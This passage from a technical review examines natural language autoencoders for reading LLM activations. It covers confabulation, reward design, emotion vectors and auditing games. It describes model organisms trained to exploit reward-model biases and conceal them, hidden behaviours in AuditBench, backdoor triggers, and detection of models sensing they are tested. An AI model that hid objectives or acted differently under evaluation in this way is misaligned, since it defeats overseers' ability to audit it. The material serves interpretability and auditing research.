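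Training can evidently remove some of the bias that the warm start introduces. But it would tend to remove the Carthage sentence even if that sentence were true, because a sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information and uses up limited space.

Falsehoods that vary with the text are a separate case. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. For an ad for a Latin American textile art workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A judge then checked the finished NLA's claims against the text and labeled those that were true of it "plausible".

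| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed tenfold in how many of their claims were plausible. In the one that started from falsehoods, 99.3% of claims were implausible. An auditor who saw only the reconstruction scores could not tell which NLA to trust.

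The false summaries did contain some truth, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, even when everything it said about them was wrong. These words matter a lot to the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements were also related to their passages, so the reconstructor could learn to infer a text about a regional craft from a statement about Portuguese fishing villages. The experiment therefore shows that activations can be rebuilt from text with very little true content, if the rest varies in a regular way with the input. It doesn't show that they can be rebuilt from text with no true content.

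### Does training make confabulation worse?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought that training might reduce confabulation, since the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. In their NLAs for Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and found that confabulation rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90, respectively).

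The disagreement is smaller than those correlations suggest. Lek and colleagues correlated FVE with an index that gives equal weight to unsupported claims and to writing defects such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. Writing quality also declined in the Claude NLAs, so the two groups agree about that half of the index and differ over unsupported claims. In the open models, unsupported claims rose by as much as 11 percentage points as a share of all claims and of the text. Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA also got worse, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

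Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **The models.** The Claude models are probably much more capable than open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A better verbalizer may be able to improve reconstruction by adding information, where a weaker one has to guess.
- **The mix of claims.** Details are false more often than themes. If descriptions become more detailed during training, the overall rate of false claims will rise even if the verbalizer is as accurate as before about each kind.
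- **The judges.** The groups used different language models, instructions and texts to decide what counts as a supported claim.
- **The warm start.** Lek and colleagues used summaries by a Qwen model instead of Claude. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because Zhang and Turner used Claude's summaries and saw a decline too.

No one has tested these explanations against each other. The mix of claims would be the easiest explanation to check. One judge could grade themes and details separately at each stage of training for both sets of models. Until then, an auditor should measure the confabulation rate of the particular NLA in use. None of the studies found that further training with the standard reward makes descriptions substantially more truthful.

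### What point reconstruction cannot reward

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness in the standard reward. The reconstructor has to give a single best estimate, so a description can narrow down the possible activations without improving the score.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). With no description, a guess of (1, 0) has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. Now a description says, correctly, that the activation is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but a guess of (1, 0) now has an error of 0 or 4, and the average is still 2. In general, when the activation and the estimate both have length 1, the lowest achievable error is

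2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where *μ* is the mean of the activations that fit the description. Here the mean is (0, 0) both with and without the description, so the verbalizer gains nothing by supplying a true and informative fact.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), which is about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the amount of noise in their example, the best estimate without a description is roughly (0.48, 0.41), and its squared error is 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the best estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the description now earns a reward for reducing the error to less than 0.01.

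The full reward adds up such errors over many levels of noise:

*R* = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ.

ε is the noise the experimenters added, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. Apart from a term that does not depend on the description, *R* is a lower bound on the log-probability of the activation given the description. The verbalizer therefore scores well when its text makes the real activation more probable, even if the average of the remaining candidates stays the same.

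| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard reward | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the source, though a little worse for predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to users. Truthfulness improved, but at least 60% of the claims are still unsupported. It is also unclear why truthfulness improved. The new reward doesn't check claims against the source, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording. They also changed more than the reward, because they scored descriptions with a running average of the reconstructor's weights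 instead of its current weights. Denamganaï's proof also applies to this method, since a reconstructor that removes noise could just as well undo a consistent swap of words.

A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. An independent developer working on Qwen3.6-27B added a bonus for names and numbers that appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, the average share of names and numbers found in the source rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. Descriptions can therefore contain fewer false details without making reconstruction worse. But this reward can only improve claims that someone can look up, and Lek and colleagues warn that training on the source text could draw descriptions away from what the activation contains.

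### Claims about the model's thinking

All these error rates are for claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their results do not cover claims about the model's cognition. Lek and colleagues exclude claims about hidden computation from their scores, and Dingeto's audit does not test whether a description is right about what the model does with an activation. A judge can check "the passage mentions a Korean king" against the passage, but there is no similar record for checking a claim that a model suspects or intends something.

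We therefore can't conclude from the measured error rate that 75% of an NLA's claims about a model's thinking are false. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the measured rate as a lower bound for such claims, but the true rate could be lower, because a claim like "the model suspects a test" is broad, and broad claims about the input are right more often than detailed ones. The true rate could also be higher, because the verbalizer first learned to make claims about a model's thinking from Claude's guesses.

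The rules of thumb that work for claims about the input, such as trusting a thematic claim that keeps recurring, may also fail here. Suppose an NLA's descriptions of a simulated fraud mention a safety evaluation at eight of ten neighbouring tokens. If the prompt reads like a safety evaluation, a verbalizer that was only describing the prompt would mention one just as often.

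## When do words impose human categories?

An NLA's claims about a model's thinking are hard to check, so it matters where their words come from. Words like "suspects", "Monday" and "desperate" reflect categories that English speakers use. If a network uses different categories, a description can mislead readers even when no part of it is plainly false.

### Where a verbalizer gets its vocabulary

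Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbalizers on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only a passage and guessed what a model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. They prompted Claude for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. They say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" so that the verbalizer starts with something like its eventual task, and they accept that this brings in "unknown biases".

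The prompt also suggests kinds of feature to look for, such as an unclosed bracket, a formal register, a thesis that now needs evidence, or hedging words like "may". These are a grammarian's or a literary critic's categories. One training passage, about arrests in Korea in 1519, broke off in the middle of the name "Joseon". Opus wrote that the name needed completing, that the style was that of a formal chronicle, and that quoted dialogue would probably follow. The target model's activation may have contained those things as separate parts, but Opus would have written the same summary if it hadn't, and the verbalizer would have learned to produce that summary from the activation. The number of parts is also imposed from outside, because the verbalizer's own prompt asks for four or five snippets whether the activation is dominated by one thing or holds fifty.

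Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary documents instead of chats, since an ordinary document has no assistant whose thoughts Opus might try to guess. They did not study how well this worked. The verbalizer can also introduce mental vocabulary because it is a copy of a model that has already learned how an AI assistant talks about itself. Šekrst and Geld cite research that tracked this kind of talk across stages of training and concluded that models learn it from training, not by reading their internal states.

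Reinforcement learning can remove some borrowed language, as the experiment with Carthage showed. But it doesn't reward replacing "the model suspects a test" with "the prompt resembles a benchmark" if both phrases help the reconstructor equally. An experimenter could test how much the warm start affects the wording by training one NLA on summaries written in mental terms and another on summaries written purely in terms of likely next words. If only the first NLA went on to describe suspicions, the word "suspects" would reflect how the summaries were written.

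### One state, several possible contents

Suppose a state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. Šekrst and Geld point out that it could stand for Texas, for that group of three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor and others raised against theories that define a state's content by its causes. The earlier case of a fox that sets off a "dog" state is an example.

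"Being tested" has the same difficulty. To check their NLA's mentions of testing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness of evaluation, and had Claude rewrite test prompts to be more realistic. The mentions generally changed as expected. But a realistic rewrite changes several things at once. In one example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a chatty message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rewrite is less like a test, less formal and less like a benchmark, so a state that tracked any one of these properties would have weakened.

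The steering experiment is stronger evidence against the format explanation, because its direction came from two matched prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. But steering may have strengthened the general idea of testing without creating any belief about the current conversation. The NLA's descriptions don't separate these possibilities either. The excerpts counted as signs of awareness included "Consistent with swebench task format" and a remark about the conventions of MMLU-style questions in Hausa or Yoruba. SWE-bench and MMLU are well-known benchmarks, but both excerpts describe a format. The grader also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

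To tell the candidates apart, an experimenter needs cases in which testing and benchmark format come separately:

| Prompt | If the state tracks testing | If it tracks benchmark format | If it tracks either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | Active | Active | Active |
| Real request in ordinary prose | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Test disguised as a real request | Active | Inactive | Active |
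| Real request in benchmark format | Inactive | Active | Active |

A study that compares only benchmark tests with ordinary requests will get the same results whether the network's state tracks "being tested" or "benchmark format". Choosing one label adds no observations, and both labels will predict new cases of the same kind equally well. Tests disguised as ordinary requests, and ordinary requests in benchmark format, can rule out particular rival interpretations, but others remain. For example, a disguised test may still have an overly neat plot or a company name that sounds invented, and the state might track that.

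The network may also have no finer distinction for a label to capture. If tests and benchmark formatting nearly always occurred together in the training data, training did little to make the network distinguish them. An English label for just one of them could then impose a distinction that the network doesn't make. Chalmers notes that philosophers widely doubt that a state's causes alone or its uses alone can fix its content. He also notes that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. An auditor can record this uncertainty in the description by writing, for example, "active on tests in benchmark format; not yet tried on disguised tests".

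### A circle of days

A description can also name the right thing and leave out how the network has arranged it. The best-studied case is the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle, as Engels, Michaud and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In an idealised version, we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and give day *d* the position

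(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7)).

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

Each day is a seventh of a turn, about 51.4°, from the next. To add some number of days, we turn the point by that many sevenths. If turning Monday by the required amount would take it to (*c*, *s*), then turning any point (*x*, *y*) by the same amount takes it to

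(*xc* − *ys*, *xs* + *yc*).

Finding the day three days after Saturday, for example, requires the turn that takes Monday to Thursday, so *c* = −0.90 and *s* = 0.43. The first coordinate is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(0.43) ≈ 0.62, and the second is (−0.22)(0.43) + (−0.97)(−0.90) ≈ 0.78, which are the coordinates of Tuesday. Because the circle returns to its starting point after seven days, the network needs no separate step to handle the new week. On a straight line, 5 + 3 would give 8, which is not the number of any day, and the network would then have to subtract 7.

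If an activation sits at (1, 0), the sentence "the model is thinking of Monday" is true. It would also be true of a network that stored the days as seven unrelated, equally distant directions and had to memorise the answer to every sum. The sentence leaves out that Tuesday and Sunday are closest to Monday, that Thursday and Friday are farthest away, and that rotation performs addition. A single linear probe would also miss most of this. A probe along (1, 0) scores Monday highest but can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both score 0.62. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA describes what one activation encodes and does not currently show the geometry among activations or the algorithm that a model runs.

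Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping SAE features with similar directions and plotting what each group encoded. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 right, about as many as expected from guessing. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so the two larger models evidently use the circle.

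*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using ordinary numbers rather than by turning a circle of months. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Patching the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. The expected sum appeared in over 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month. At the last token, where the answer forms, the answer was already present at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

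Llama represents the day or month in the question on a circle, and the answer on a circle again, but it does the sum with ordinary numbers. The diagram suggested a tidy but incorrect account of the mechanism, as a fluent sentence can. A verbalizer that wrote "the model is thinking of the number 14" would have been right, but a judge who compared that description with a question about August would probably have marked it as a confabulation. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so Mistral may work differently.

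### Is the space between the days meaningful?

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) have since examined what happens between the named points, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.99 versus 0.89 for weekdays and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages.

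A point between two days on such a curve may not represent a time between them, such as late on Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does in Mistral, where the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Hours of the day moved the activation at most 6.3° round the ring, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the hours did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by more than an hour.

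Even when a prompt said that a flight left "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring instead of into the gap between the days. Steering at layer 2 had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring, and suggest that Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth results because they steered close to the output.

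Here the human words fit better than the interpolated curve. That is less surprising for weekdays, which are discrete, than it would be for colours or ages. Gupta and colleagues also caution that researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Still, the curve was the researchers' own assumption, just as a label would have been.

### Concepts that have no word

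A harder case is a concept that people have never needed. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that astonished experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move followed a general pattern for which players had no concept. They also describe work by Schut and colleagues, who looked inside AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, for concepts that were new to chess but that people could learn. Schut and colleagues taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title in some form of the game.

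Hewitt and colleagues conclude that researchers should coin words for what they find. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", would remind readers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out. In a small demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues kept a language model's weights fixed and learned input vectors for a few new words, including one for the model's own notion of a good response. People could then use these words in ordinary prompts.

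One objection is that a long enough description in existing words would work. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible but think it impractical, like talking about property without the word "house". Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a system better than people at something is likely to have more concepts that people lack. How much a system's concepts differ from ours may depend on how it learned. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, whereas language models start from human writing, though later training on tasks with automatic rewards may take them further from it.

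People still have to learn what a newly coined word refers to. If an NLA's verbalizer consistently used an odd phrase for a state that has no name, it would therefore look exactly like a verbalizer that had developed a private code. The penalty on unusual wording discourages both, so the verbalizer is likely to describe such a state with whichever familiar words most improve the reconstruction. Readers will then interpret those words in their ordinary sense.

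A description may leave out information even when there is an ordinary word for it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other methods can detect the trigger from the model's internals. They don't know whether an NLA's description would include it, so a description that mentions no trigger is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. If the trigger were an ordinary English word and the description still left it out, the cause would be that the verbalizer, which begins as a copy of the model, can't put this part of the activation into words. A larger vocabulary would not fix that.

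### Belief, goal and trait

Chalmers defends a modified form of mental vocabulary on the grounds that it helps us predict behaviour. If we know a system's goals and what it takes to be true, we can often work out what it will do. He imagines a "thought log" for a chess program. In this log, the program has the goal of winning and assigns an 80% probability to winning if it moves its queen to f8, so it adopts that move as a goal and makes it.

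On this view, calling a state a belief commits us to a prediction about how it combines with goals. In the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, the model gave even numbers when a line of code rewarded them. If it believed that even numbers brought a reward, then telling it to earn as little reward as possible should make it choose odd ones. If the same state pushed it towards even numbers whatever its instructions, "a tendency to say even numbers" would be a better description. Varying the goal might distinguish these possibilities, which editing the description from "reward" to "penalty" could not do.

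Everyday terms such as "belief" and "desire" may need replacing. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard them as crude notions from folk psychology, and Chalmers accepts that AI may call for more precise categories. He also wants a thought log to allow for propositions that we can't express in our language, perhaps by using new notation. Some contents may not be sentence-like. A mouse's internal map of a maze can be right or wrong, but it is not a list of statements, and a list would describe it badly.

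Even a simple label can involve an unstated choice between categories. Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature labelled "sycophancy". Chalmers points out that a model, like a person, can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The feature might represent the idea of sycophancy in a text, a goal of being sycophantic, or a trait of the model's own behaviour. An auditor who saw the feature active while the model summarised a novel about courtiers would want to know which of these it represented.

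### Emotion words

The most detailed test of whether human categories fit uses emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories for each word. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce the influence of unrelated properties, they also removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text.

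This procedure can't discover an emotion that has no name, and it gives a vector for every word on the list, because an average always exists. Tests of the vectors provide better evidence. The vectors responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it, and to the size of a dose of Tylenol when the rest of the sentence barely changed. The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding the vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector had predicted the original choices. The human words therefore identify directions that affect what the model does.

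Emotion words can still suggest too much. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, including that of a character in a story. They found no lasting activity that recorded the assistant's own emotional state, though the model can compute one from earlier tokens. The evidence is therefore closer to "desperation is relevant to the next few words" than to "the model is desperate", which suggests a continuing mood. The researchers call the model's emotion-like behaviour "functional emotions" and say that the term does not imply subjective experience.

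The arrangement of the vectors is informative because nobody put it into the labels. The vectors varied most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant (valence), and another direction ran from calm to excited (arousal), as in a standard psychological model of human emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Its valence axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings, compared with 0.81 for Claude. Arousal matched about as well as in Claude, but only in late layers and with the full list of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), other researchers have found a circular arrangement of valence and arousal in Llama and Qwen, and have steered along the two axes to change how readily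 those models refuse or flatter.

Similar geometry in several models suggests that the pattern does not come from one company's training. But Claude wrote the stories for Gemma too, so the result concerns emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. Much of the pattern was also present in Gemma's token vectors before any layer processed them, where valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48. Part of the resemblance to human psychology may therefore reflect which words tend to appear in which kinds of story. The comparison also uses only human schemes for describing emotion. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people describe emotions both as separate categories, such as anger and joy, and as positions along continuous axes. A network could roughly match both schemes and still be organised in a third way.

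### What people can report about themselves

People also give fluent accounts of their own minds, and psychologists have studied for decades when to trust them. Šekrst and Geld present this research as a guide to reading NLAs. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people may draw on the situation and on general beliefs about why anyone would act that way. Critics replied in 1978 that the evidence came from comparing individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person could observe.

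In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues recorded which of two faces each person chose as more attractive, secretly swapped the photographs on some trials, and asked for the reasons behind the choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. These explanations used much the same language as explanations of real choices, so a reader could not have identified the false ones from their wording. In a 2021 study with a brain–computer interface, however, people's reports drew on both internal evidence about the decision and misleading feedback, and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

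K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports within narrower limits. People can often report what they are attending to during a task, such as the digits they are carrying in a sum. Explaining why they made a decision takes further inference and is less reliable. A 2011 review of 94 studies fits this distinction. Simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

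A verbalizer differs from a person thinking aloud because it reads a stored activation after the event and is a separate network from the one that did the computing. Šekrst and Geld find it closer to Peter Carruthers's theory that we learn our own beliefs by interpreting ourselves much as we interpret other people. Ericsson and Simon's distinction between reporting information and explaining a decision still helps sort an NLA's claims. "The user's first language may be Russian" is a report of information that might be in the activation. "The model replied in Russian because it doubted the user's English" is an explanation of a decision, so testing it requires the kind of independent record that made the swapped photographs informative.

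### The case for ordinary words

There is good reason to expect a language model to represent many human concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that it learns by predicting what people write, and that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents frustration will better predict what each customer writes. The same argument applies to suspicion, politeness and the days of the week. The argument is weaker for states that only help the model process text, and for anything the model learns later from rewards that don't depend on human writing.

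Sentences can also express relations that a list of features leaves out. Suppose an SAE shows active features for "Russian", "native speaker" and "user". The user might be a native speaker of Russian, might be asking how to find one, or might have denied being one, and a sentence can distinguish these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this flexibility as a main advantage of NLAs over methods whose descriptions are weighted sums from a fixed vocabulary. They add that a verbalizer may be able to use information that an activation stores in a way no linear method can read.

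Human categories also enter geometric evidence, through probe labels and feature labels. Engels and colleagues trained their circular probe on calendar positions, so their labels specified the calendar structure in advance. The circle they found among SAE features is better evidence that the network itself arranges calendar positions this way, because the SAE was trained without such labels. An auditor who distrusts the word "suspects" in an NLA's description gains little by switching to a probe trained on examples that someone sorted into "suspects" and "does not suspect".

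### Signs of a poor fit

A category probably fits a state badly if things outside the category affect the state as much as things inside it. For example, "time" may be the wrong category for the weekday ring, because "very rainy" shifted days along it, and weather should not move a day towards its neighbour if the ring encodes time. Such comparisons are easy to make, and they also work for mental terms such as "suspects a test".

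Interventions can also reveal a mismatch, when a change that the category predicts doesn't happen. For example, moving an activation towards Tuesday did not make the hour any later. Almost any label for a state will predict its most obvious effect, so it helps to also test predictions that follow only from the category's wider meaning.

Unstable boundaries are another sign. When Hollowell sorted Gemma's emotion vectors into ten families, about a third of the assignments changed with the random starting point of the sorting procedure. The broad families were recognisable, so "something like fear" would be a safer description than saying that the model distinguishes dread from panic. A vector's peak, the token where it is most active, is harder to interpret. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves, and even in documents containing the emotion's name,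 the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The vectors may partly track something other than emotion. But earlier research found that models gather information about sentiment at punctuation marks and names, so an auditor should look at the whole passage before rejecting a label because of its peak.

When a concept has no word, the only sign of it may be that an NLA rebuilds some activations poorly. If an NLA rebuilds most activations well but does much worse on one recognisable group, such as those from a particular kind of agentic task, its descriptions may be missing something that those activations have in common. The group may also have been rare in the NLA's training data. Training the NLA further on that group would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should fix the second problem but may not fix the first.

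## Which tools help when the right answer is known?

Researchers can't check most claims about a model's internal states against a known answer, so they compare tools on questions they can answer some other way. In an auditing game, they train a hidden trait into a model and see whether an auditor can find it with a given tool. In a prediction test, an auditor predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, and the researchers then make the edit to check. Both designs measure uplift, how much better the auditor does with the tool than without it. NLAs gave clear uplift in one auditing game, but NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs all gave none in a prediction test with almost 2,800 questions.

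### Auditing games

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an early auditing game. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, without knowing what the objective was or how the model had acquired it. Three teams found it, using methods that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of its training data. Because the teams combined methods, their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Researchers have since used AI agents as auditors, which can repeat the same game many times with different tools.

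A single model organism may be unusually easy or hard to read, so a fair comparison of tools needs many. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The paper tests an auditing agent with different sets of tools and reports gaps between how well tools perform alone and how well they work when the agent uses them. These gaps can arise because the agent has to try the right prompt, look at the right token, notice the important line among irrelevant ones and follow it up. A verbalizer may therefore mention the hidden trait somewhere in its text without helping the agent find it.

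### The NLA auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA in a game with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier, which exploits the biases of reward models. Its makers first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

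The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original game. It could talk to the target model and, in some runs, also read NLA descriptions, inspect SAE features or search training data. At the end of each run, it submitted a report on the root cause of the target model's misalignment and as many of the resulting quirks as it could find.

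A report won if it established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon. The agent could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training data that described the biases, or finding internal evidence that the model classed its own behaviour as reward-model bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had adjusted until its verdicts matched theirs on 22 reports. They had added the clause about internal evidence because reports with such evidence got too little credit under an earlier rubric. The clause makes sense for audits where no training data is available, but it also suits tools that write sentences, because an agent can quote one of those sentences as the evidence.

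Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the win rates for agents without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the other combinations compared.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12% to 15% of games, compared with under 3% without the NLA | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No improvement over searching | No reliable improvement |
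| All training data | Improved the win rate | No reliable improvement |

The documents about the Oxford study were in the pretraining text. Agents that could search only this text often found them almost immediately. Agents with access to all the data did worse. They seemed to expect misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there.

When agents had no access to training data, the NLA raised their win rate at least fourfold, but they still lost about six games in seven. Repeating the audit would improve the odds of winning at least once. If each run independently has a 13% chance of winning, the chance of at least one win in ten runs is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. If each run has a 3% chance, it is about 26%. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

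In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. These descriptions appeared most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. The NLA helped agents connect a quirk they had already seen to the common cause, but did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found.

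The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The text from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, as the main Claude NLAs were, often mentioned specific biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias. An auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

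Another complication is that the NLA began with the organism's knowledge of the secret. Its training text never mentioned the Oxford study, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the training drew out this latent knowledge. That is a useful way to discover a secret, but it differs from reading the secret in an activation. The contrast between layers is some evidence that the NLA did read the activation. If the later-layer NLAs also started as copies of the organism, they had the same knowledge but did not mention reward models. The NLA's initial knowledge also makes the comparison with the SAE uneven, because an SAE trained on general text starts with no knowledge of the study.

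### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had implanted. Its method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds surprising responses to ordinary prompts and tests possible causes by editing the prompts.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters became "a" and "b" and the arithmetic stayed the same, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled the model.

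Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into questions as follows:

1. They sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, about nine-tenths of them from real users' conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses, and wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising each one.
3. An agent built on Opus tried 10 to 15 edits per behaviour. After each edit, another model applied the same yes-or-no question to 30 new responses.
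4. Judges discarded investigations whose experiments did not support their conclusions.
5. Each remaining experiment could become a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points.

A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The researchers dropped everything in between to keep sampling noise from determining the label. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counted as true. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had considered those edits promising enough to try. The model that described the edits did not see the results, so its wording could not reveal them.

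Further filters removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results did not repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, split about evenly between true and false.

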